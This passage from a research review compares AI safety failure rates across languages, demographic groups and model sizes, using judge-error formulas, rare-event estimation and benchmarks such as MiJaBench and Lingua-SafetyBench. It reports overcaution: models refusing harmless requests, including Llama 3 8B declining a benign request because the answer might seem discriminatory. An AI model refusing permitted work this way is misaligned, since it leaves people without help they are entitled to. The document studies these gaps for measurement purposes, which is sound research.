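Most multilingual tests translate English requests by machine. A bad translation can make a request incomprehensible, or lose whatever made it harmful. Even a good one may leave out the slang, local euphemisms and mixing of languages that people use. Gaikwad checked for translation noise by keeping only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 points. This suggests that gross errors had little effect, but both systems could leave out the same euphemism. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends that native speakers write or validate the test cases.

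Automated judges can create a gap where none exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α).

Here α is the true rate of unsafe responses, t is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. In the paper's example, two models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

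The same formula applies when comparing two languages. False alarms matter more as models get safer. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 4% in both English and Hausa, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in each. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe in English and 9% in Hausa, the measured rates will be about 4.6% in English and 12.2% in Hausa. The judge's errors create this entire gap, which is almost the same as the gap between the larger model's common and rare rates in the invented example. Errors can also go the other way. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that automated judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, which could hide unsafe answers.

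Over-refusal distorts comparisons because a model can lower its unsafe-response rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Some tests even count answers to harmless requests as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

The best example is *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, which tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a filter that flags harmful text. The test included hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resembled hate, such as posts quoting it to oppose it. In Arabic, the larger filter missed 63% of the hateful statements, compared with 50% for the smaller one, but it wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones, compared with 43%. Whether scale seems to have improved the filter therefore depends on whether one looks at misses or false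 alarms.

The larger filter mostly flagged fewer statements. A fairer measure is how often a filter scores a hateful statement above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. By that measure, Arabic barely improved, from 55% to 59%, and Hindi in Latin letters stayed at 54%. The average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened. This supports the view that common cases gain more from scale, although the comparison covers only two sizes and the filter was built to judge chatbot requests rather than hate speech.

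### Gaps that appear by chance

Many multilingual studies report the gap between the best and worst language. Some of that gap is always due to chance, because noisy results differ even when the true error rate is the same in every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured this effect by simulation. If ten languages each have a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases, the expected gap is 9.2 percentage points. With 400 test cases per language, it is still 4.6 points.

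The expected gap also grows with the number of languages. With 100 cases per language, it is 6.9 points for five languages and 11.1 for twenty. A 2026 study that covers more languages than a 2023 study may therefore show a wider gap even if the models' behaviour has not changed.

To check for this, researchers can shuffle the results among languages many times and see how large a gap arises by chance. They also need bigger tests. Reliably detecting that one language is 10 points worse than the others takes about 200 items per language, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800. Many of the African-language safety tests described earlier have only a few hundred items per language, so they could miss a 5-point gap.

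### Estimating events too rare to sample

Larger tests don't help much when a failure occurs once in a million requests. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem, which they call low-probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a given model's output has some yes-or-no property, over an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

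The researchers used three tiny language models and tested methods for estimating the probability of a simple event, that the model's top prediction is one particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

The more accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs that made the event likely, then gave each result less weight the more they had favoured its input. This works only if the search finds some inputs that cause the event. The other methods recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it and extended that distribution into the tail. The better version assumed that two parts of the activity were independent of each other.

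A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found that both assumptions can fail. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. The independence assumption tended to produce overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

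### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Anthropic's forecasting method, introduced earlier, handles more realistic behaviour. It starts with each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. It then converts p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n reaches, the method assumes that for large n

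log(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

The researchers estimate the constants a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then use the line to find ψₙ for a much larger n. They convert ψₙ back to get the forecast, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the risk by the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases take it to about −2.7 and then −1.8, so one query in 100,000 should have a risk of at least 10⁻¹·⁸, or about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

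Anthropic made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the actual result. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

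For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling many full answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In a smaller test that did sample answers, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the tail has a particular shape, called a Gumbel tail, and that the ten riskiest test queries are far enough into the tail to show that shape. Rare languages could easily make the second assumption false. If one query in 10,000 is in a language where the model seldom refuses, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the true risk would rise sharply somewhere beyond the range the test covers.

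A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is accurate enough for deciding whether a danger is likely to appear after release. But it can't distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 3, so it is too imprecise for most questions about the gap between rare and common cases.

### Rare answers to the same question

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply if someone asks again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%. The ranking of the models also changed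 with the number of answers. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers sampled about 1,000 answers per request.

The number of answers sampled per request matters as much as the choice between a difference and a ratio. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful in English and a 1% chance in Hausa. With one answer per request, the ratio is 10 and the difference is 0.9 points. With 1,000 answers per request, 63% of English requests and nearly all Hausa requests get at least one harmful answer, so the ratio drops to 1.6 and the difference grows to 37 points.

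Generating ten thousand answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the inputs. They sampled from an altered, less safe copy of the model and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable judge, and the altered copy has to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. For a single request, it doesn't assume a particular shape for the tail.

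They also found that innocent rewording of a request in English could change the risk enormously. In one case, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. This is a problem for multilingual tests, most of which use one translation of each request, because some of the apparent effect of language may come from the wording. Testing several versions of each request in every language, including English, would help to separate the two effects.

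Each of these estimates also depends on the prompts used. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, and the results varied substantially with the distribution of artificial prompts. They caution against treating these figures as rates in real use.

None of these methods by itself shows how the gap changes with model size. Wu and Hilton used models of three sizes, but their aim was to compare estimation methods. To measure this change, researchers would have to estimate the risk separately for common and rare prompts, using the same method on several sizes of model from one family. They could probably do this for open models in English and Hausa with Angell and colleagues' sampling method, if someone first checked the judge's accuracy in Hausa.

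## Small subgroups, from image classifiers to protection against hate speech

Inputs can also be common or rare within a single language, for example because of the group of people a request is about. The earliest experiments on such subgroups, from 2020 to 2024, used image and text classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. But researchers could vary the size of these models while keeping the data fixed, and they found that the effect of model size on performance for a small group can reverse when the training method changes.

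### Birds against the wrong background

A spurious feature is one that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which a classifier must tell land birds from water birds. Most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. It then fails on exceptions such as a gull in a forest.

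Suppose 95% of the pictures have the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95%, but it misclassifies every water bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 0%.

Medical systems have made the same kind of mistake. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. They did poorly on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

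### Why size hurt in one study but not in the next

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers of increasing size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the rare group was blond men. Larger models made fewer errors on average but more errors on the rare groups.

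The explanation involves memorisation. A model that is large enough to get every training picture right can learn what water birds look like, or it can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions. The second way requires less memorising if the background is a reliable clue and there are few exceptions. In Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example helps with similar cases later, but here it lets the model keep using the wrong clue, so the model still misclassifies new pictures of gulls in forests.

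Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, seemed to find the opposite. They varied the depth and width of several image classifiers and of BERT, an early language model, and larger models never did significantly worse on the rare groups. For networks pretrained on other images, increasing the depth from 18 layers to 152 cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size also helped pretrained models on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is a negation such as "never". Size made little difference on CelebA, and models trained from scratch got neither better nor worse as they got larger.

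The two studies trained their models differently. Sagawa and colleagues gave examples from the rare groups extra weight. This helped small models but not large ones, probably because large models could fit every training example whatever its weight. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues had also tried ordinary training and found that models of every size performed poorly on the rare groups, so larger models had little room to do worse. Both results can therefore be true, because increasing size removed the benefit of the extra weight but did no further harm under ordinary training.

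Pretraining also seems to matter, since only pretrained models improved with size. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when developers don't know which examples belong to which group. When developers do know, directly minimising the loss on the worst-off group generally works better than ordinary training.

### Balancing the data

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of scale also depends on how the training classes are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Balancing the classes means, for example, showing a model as many blond people as non-blond ones, and it requires no information about subgroups. With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 40 percentage points. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group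 accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

The best way to balance the classes depended on the dataset. Discarding pictures from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the already scarce land birds on water. Showing the smaller class more often, the other common method, eventually made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and on a set of online comments, probably because the models overfitted to the few rare examples they saw repeatedly.

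A developer with ten Hausa refusals could run into the same problem by repeating them thousands of times.

### Making a trained model smaller

Researchers can also study the effect of size by compressing a model. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), remove parts of the network (pruning) or store its parameters less precisely (quantisation). Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, tested 18 compression methods and settings on BERT. The original had 109 million parameters and the smallest version 4 million.

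The results went in opposite directions on different datasets. On MultiNLI and a task of sorting US Supreme Court opinions by subject, smaller models mostly did worse on the worst group. Three of the smallest got nothing right in the worst group of court opinions. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and the subgroups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". There, most compressed models, even the 4-million-parameter version, did better than the original.

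Gee and colleagues suggest that shrinking BERT helps on CivilComments because the full-sized model easily overfits the dataset. The work on balancing suggests a related explanation, class imbalance. CivilComments has almost eight examples in its larger class for every one in its smaller class, while MultiNLI is already balanced, and Gee and colleagues used ordinary training without rebalancing. Size therefore helped on the balanced dataset and hurt on the very unbalanced one, as LaBonte and colleagues also found. Size wasn't the only influence, since two distilled models with 67 million parameters each had different worst-group accuracies, and neither was better on all three datasets.

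Studies of modern language models also reach different conclusions about how compression affects demographic groups. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes an earlier test of 50 quantised models in which average bias scores changed by less than 2%, but the effects on demographic groups differed by up to 18.6%. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation generally preserved the original pattern across groups without widening the gap. A review in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the question open because results vary with method, subject and group.

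Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested how compression affects knowledge of common and rare facts in three chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Before compression, the models answered questions about famous subjects correctly about 30 percentage points more often than questions about obscure ones. Mild compression changed this gap little. Heavier compression shrank it because the models lost a larger share of their knowledge about famous subjects, though they still knew more about these than about obscure ones.

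If compression has the opposite effect of adding capacity, this result fits the view that common cases gain more as capacity grows. But compressing a finished model is different from training a small one, and a few of the correct answers about obscure subjects may have been lucky guesses, which compression wouldn't affect much.

### Larger vision models and larger datasets

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the nearest modern equivalent of the bird experiments. The researchers tested 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They tested each model on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, on recognising blond hair in CelebA, and on UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. For example, a pickup truck in UrbanCars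 might appear on a city street beside a traffic light, both of which wrongly suggest a city car.

In 26 comparisons, the models differed only in the size of the image-processing part. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars, although on UrbanCars it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. A larger model was therefore reliably better at ordinary recognition, but about as likely to do worse on the worst group as to do better.

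The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than the number of parameters did. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.41 with training set size and 0.05 with parameter count, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size, though differences in the models' designs may explain part of this gap.

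More data doesn't always help the worst-off group, though. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), Shen, Raji and Chen studied models that predict which intensive-care patients will die, in cases where a hospital has no more of its own records to train on. Adding records from another hospital sometimes improved predictions and sometimes made them worse, including for the worst-off subgroup. Extra records give the model more to learn from, but they can also make the training data less like the patients it will be used on. Similarly, more English text about disability might do little to improve a language model's behaviour towards disabled people in Nigeria.

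### Protection against hate speech

Chat models can fail small groups by writing hateful text about them while refusing to write it about others. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) measured this with MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 adversarial prompts that ask for hateful text about 16 minority groups. The prompts cover 13 groups in English and 9 in Portuguese, with about 2,000 for each group in each language.

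The researchers gave every prompt to 14 models: four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three language models judged the 615,454 answers by majority vote. One of these judges, Llama 3.3 70B, was also among the 14 models tested. On a sample of 2,112 answers, the judges' verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 90.5% of the time.

On average, the models refused 25% of the English attacks. The refusal rate was 12 points higher for attacks on Black people and 8 points lower for attacks on people with mental or physical disabilities. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, refusing 54% of attacks on Black people and 12% of those on people with mental disabilities.

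The table compares the smallest and largest model in each open family. The spread is the standard deviation of the refusal rates across the 13 English groups, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The group rates may be off by a point because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | All groups | Black people | Mental disability | Physical disability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.004 |
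| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 31% | 7% | 8% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 11% | 5% | 4% | 0.025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 42% | 11% | 10% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 43% | 37% | 32% | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 67% | 37% | 40% | 0.10 |

Brito and colleagues conclude that scaling widens the gap because the added capacity of larger models protects dominant groups and neglects less represented ones. They write that the two disability groups "stagnate" at 7% and 8% in Qwen3.

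### Did the larger models neglect anyone?

The gap in unsafe-response rates between Black people and people with mental disabilities widened in all three families, whether measured as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

However, Qwen3 32B refused more attacks on each of the 13 groups than the 1.7B model did, so "neglect" is too strong a word. Refusals of attacks on the two disability groups more than tripled. Across the three families, the largest model refused more attacks than the smallest in 38 of the 39 combinations of family and group. The exception was mental disability in Llama, where the refusal rate stayed at 37%.

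The smallest Qwen3 model is also a poor baseline because it complied with nearly everything. If every group had a true refusal rate of 2%, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.003 with 2,000 prompts per group. The measured spread of 0.004 is barely larger. As Brito and colleagues also note, the model treated the groups equally because it protected none of them. Some of the increase to 0.062 comes simply from a model starting to refuse prompts at all.

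Llama is better evidence for their view, since even its smallest model refused about a third of the attacks. From the 1B to the 3B model, both from version 3.2, refusals rose from 43% to 49% for Black people but fell from 37% to 25% for people with mental disabilities, who were already less protected. The latter rate recovered to 34% in the 8B model and 37% in the 70B model, although these come from other versions of Llama. Safety could be falling before it rises as models become more capable.

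Or the smallest Llama may have looked safer than it was. It refused 36% of the attacks overall, more than Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B or GPT-4o mini. Brito and colleagues take this as proof that a small model can protect groups fairly evenly, and the result does suggest that a company's safety training can matter more than size. But the judges also counted an answer as safe if the model changed the subject, which a weak model may do because it has failed to follow a long prompt.

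The Portuguese results make this more likely. The 1B model refused 64% of the attacks in Portuguese, almost twice its English rate, while the 3B and 8B models refused 38% and 34%. A model that small is unlikely to be better at recognising attacks in its weaker language.

A model's spread is also a poor measure of how well it protects a particular group. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the widest spreads, but it refused 38% of the attacks on its worst-protected group, people with physical disabilities, while Qwen3 32B refused only 31% of the attacks on its best-protected group.

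### Is rarity the reason?

Brito and colleagues attribute the ranking of groups to training data dominated by American discussions, in which some groups are much more visible than others. They did not measure how often each group appears in any model's pretraining text or safety data.

Some of the results don't fit a simple link between frequency and protection. Women are almost certainly mentioned often in any large collection of text, but the models protected them slightly less than average in English. In Portuguese, the models protected the elderly least. Qwen3 32B, from a Chinese company, refused 12% of attacks on Chinese people and 18% of those on Native Americans. How often a group appears in safety data might explain the ranking better, but outsiders can't check this because companies seldom publish that data.

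The requests may also differ in difficulty. MiJaBench uses the same number of prompts and the same attack styles for every group, but the hateful claims vary between groups. A notorious racist claim may be easier to recognise than a less familiar insult about disability.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing only the name of the group. They inserted the names of 41 groups into the same 800 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often when the request was about Mexicans, transgender people, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was about Americans, Canadians, French people, men or Taoists.

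The least protected groups therefore include both Americans, who appear constantly in English text, and Taoists, who seldom do. Ethiopians and Congolese people were among the most protected nationalities in Llama, though they must be much rarer in its training text than the French. Refusals seem to depend less on how often people write about a group than on how strongly they associate it with prejudice. If so, the models may protect disabled people weakly because the training text contains few examples of hatred towards them, even if it often mentions disability.

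GPT-4o's responses showed no statistically significant difference by gender, but every other combination of model and kind of group tested did show one. Khorramrouz and Levy didn't include disability or compare different sizes of the same model, so their study can't confirm or refute the claim about scaling.

They did test some rarer combinations, such as transgender people of a particular nationality. When one of the two identities usually drew refusals and the other seldom did, the models generally refused about as often as they did for the more protected identity alone. This is mildly encouraging for rare cases, because models may protect a combination that hardly ever appears in training if they already protect one of the identities in it. Protection can also depend on who is speaking. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that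 five models' refusals of requests for jokes often changed when the speaker and the target swapped identities.

### Leaving a group out of training

Brito and colleagues also tested whether protection carries over from one group to another. They used preference optimisation to train Llama 3.2 1B to favour a refusal by Gemini over its own harmful answer to the same attack. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, and the model's refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

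Another run left out the style of attack that the model resisted least. The refusal rate for that style rose from 0.06 to 0.39. Refusal evidently carried over more easily to a new group than to a new kind of attack.

This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need safety examples for every group, and that even a model with 1 billion parameters has enough capacity to protect a group missing from that training. If a small model can learn broader protection from a different set of examples, the gaps that the scaling results show in larger models need not be caused by their size.

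The test was fairly easy, though. The training data still covered several other ethnic groups, whose prompts probably resembled those about Native Americans. Leaving out both disability groups would have been a harder and more informative test. The held-out prompts also came from the same source and used the same styles of attack as the training prompts. The model might have learned to recognise those styles, or to refuse more requests of every kind.

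Only harmless requests could rule out the last possibility, and MiJaBench has none. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't assess over-refusal.

A similar experiment with image models suggests this is a real risk. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training on many kinds of spurious feature made two models more accurate on kinds they hadn't seen, but less accurate on ordinary images. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, found that the name of a group alone can trigger a refusal. For example, Llama 3 8B refused a request with no harmful intent on the grounds that the answer might seem discriminatory.

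The same audit found that smaller and regional models often had larger differences between groups than leading models, the reverse of the trend in MiJaBench. The highest rate of harmful answers for any group was about 9%, for prompts about mental disability given to Airavata, a regional model. Most MiJaBench models, by contrast, gave harmful answers to well over half the attacks. Both results could be right if gaps first widen and then narrow, as learning theory suggests. But the audit's leading models differ from its smaller ones in much more than size, and gaps between groups can only be small when all the rates are close to zero.

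## Safety across languages as models grow

Safety can be compared more cleanly across languages than across groups of people, because researchers can translate a harmful request and keep its content nearly the same. In the 2023 tests described earlier, GPT-4 was much less safe in little-used languages than in English.

Tests from 2026 cover far more models, but their results conflict on whether the gap is closing. The best evidence that it widens comes from models that accept pictures as well as text.

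### Three generations of Qwen

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 100,440 harmful pairs of text and picture in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, the text is harmful and the picture is harmless. In the rest, the text looks harmless and most of the harm is in the picture.

Seven of the models come from three generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows each generation's average rate of unsafe responses in English and Chinese and in the other eight languages.

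| Harm and generation | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.3% | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| Text, Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Text, Qwen3-VL | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 | 1.50 |
| Picture, Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 35.9% | −7.7 | 0.82 |
| Picture, Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 37.4% | −0.4 | 0.99 |
| Picture, Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 29.8% | 3.5 | 1.13 |

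When the harm was in the text, the rate of unsafe responses fell in all ten languages between the first model generation and the third, by 44 percentage points in English and Chinese and by 35 in the other eight. The gap between the two groups widened by every measure. In relative terms, the rate fell by 65% in English and Chinese and by 49% in the others. The odds of an unsafe response in the other languages went from 1.1 times those in English and Chinese to 1.8 times.

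Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the answers, but bias in its scoring probably didn't create this trend. When they repeated the analysis with a filter made by Alibaba, the gaps were 3.8, 7.9 and 12.7 points. The newer models also weren't refusing everything. Qwen3-VL refused only about 1.5% of harmless requests in both groups of languages.

The eight other languages (Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish) are hardly rare, though. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted French, German and Spanish as high-resource in their study of European languages, and even Finnish and Norwegian have far more text online than Hausa. The split suits Qwen, since Alibaba has concentrated on English and Chinese, but it means the results concern well-documented languages that one developer emphasised less.

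The language groups also overlap. In Shi and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model complied with 61% of the harmful texts in English, 59% in Russian and 77% in Finnish. Leaving out just Finnish would shrink that model's gap from 4.6 points to 3.1. The model tested from another family, Google's Gemma 3, was 7 points less safe in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

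### When the harm is in the picture

When shown harmful pictures, the oldest Qwen models were safer in the eight other languages. Shi and colleagues think this is mostly because the models understood less in those languages. To give a harmful answer, a model has to understand the picture and connect it with the question, which models do better in English and Chinese. In one of their examples, a model understood a picture and gave a harmful answer when asked in English, but misread the picture and answered a different question when asked in Arabic.

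They expect such hidden risks to emerge as models get better at reading pictures in more languages. So far the Qwen figures only partly support this. The gap changed direction, but mainly because unsafe responses fell faster in English and Chinese. In the other languages, unsafe responses rose by 1.5 points from the first generation to the second and then fell by nearly 8.

Shi and colleagues removed the innocent pictures from the harmful-text requests and retested three models from other families. Without a picture, the models complied with 19% of requests in English and Chinese and 28% in the other languages. With the original pictures, the rates were 44% and 48%. Including a relevant picture made the models much less safe but halved the gap between the two language groups, so results from tests with pictures are not directly comparable with those from text-only tests.

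### What size did within a generation

The gap grew from 2.5 to 11.9 points across three generations of Alibaba's models, while the average size of the models tested barely changed (4.5, 5 and 4.7 billion parameters). Shi and colleagues attribute the widening gap to both "scaling" and newer versions, but parameter count can't explain it. Something else that Alibaba changed, such as the training text or the safety training, must account for it.

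Comparing sizes within a generation is more informative. The published figures for Qwen2-VL are enough to calculate results for both sizes. On harmful text, the 2-billion-parameter model complied with about 73.6% of requests in English and Chinese and 73.9% in the other languages. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with 62.0% and 66.6%. The larger model was safer in both groups, but the gap between them grew from 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points. On harmful pictures, the larger model was no safer in either group, and the gap hardly changed.

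By a similar calculation, the gap for Qwen2.5-VL, with both kinds of harm combined, is about 2 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 5 in the 7-billion one. In all three generations, moving from the smallest model to the largest removed a larger share of unsafe responses in English and Chinese than in the other languages. The difference was 4 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 for Qwen3-VL. With the second judge, the difference was 1, 7 and 5 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

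These results directly support the view that common cases gain more from scale, assuming that Alibaba trained the sizes within each generation in much the same way. But they cover a narrow range, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Even the best generation complied with nearly a quarter of the harmful texts in English and Chinese. According to learning theory, a gap should widen while models are still improving at the common case, so these results can't show whether it would close later.

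Shi and colleagues also tested three larger models as a reference. The table compares them with the small Qwen models on harmful text.

| Model | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 23.7% | 26.5% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 14.3% | 34.7% | 20.3 | 2.4 |
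| Gemini 3 | 14.7% | 28.1% | 13.4 | 1.9 |

With scale, the safety gap between languages shrank in Qwen2.5-VL but widened in Qwen3-VL. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model was much safer than the smaller ones in every language. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was safer than the average small model in English and Chinese, but hardly any safer in the other languages.

Shi and colleagues give no error ranges for the larger models. Each of their rates is a whole number out of 300 or 1,200, which suggests a sample of about 150 requests per language for each kind of harm. Each difference would then be uncertain by about 5 points either way. The narrowing in Qwen2.5-VL could be due to chance, but the widening in Qwen3-VL is probably real unless the sample was unrepresentative of the full test. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller gap than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so how a developer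 trains a model can matter more than its size.

### Judging conversations in African languages

Larger models seem to do better at a related task in languages that really are low-resource. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell if a chatbot had broken a set of rules. The test began with questions from a project in which 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote difficult queries for six African countries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for answering each question, such as how to handle a false belief about smoking among young Nigerians. Other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them.

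The researchers machine-translated the rules and conversations into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test cases. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
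|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen, 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model did better in African languages and had a smaller gap between those languages and English. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, also had the best score, 80.6, when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues call size a "multilingual safety buffer".

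Part of the narrowing was unavoidable, because the small models already scored nearly 100 in English and had little room to improve. From the smaller Llama model to the larger one, the shortfall from 100 fell from 3.8 to 1.5 points in English and from 30.3 to 23.5 points in African languages. The gap therefore narrowed in points, but the African-language shortfall grew from 8 times the English one to 16 times.

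In the two OpenAI families, by contrast, the larger models did worse. These families are gpt-oss and a safeguard version trained specially to apply safety rules. The larger safeguard model scored 26 points below the smaller one when the rules and conversation were both in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training fitted the larger model too closely to English patterns. But they didn't test this, and both larger models also did slightly worse in English, so language may not be the only problem. The safeguard model recovered most of its score when the rules were in English, which suggests it had trouble reading the translated rules.

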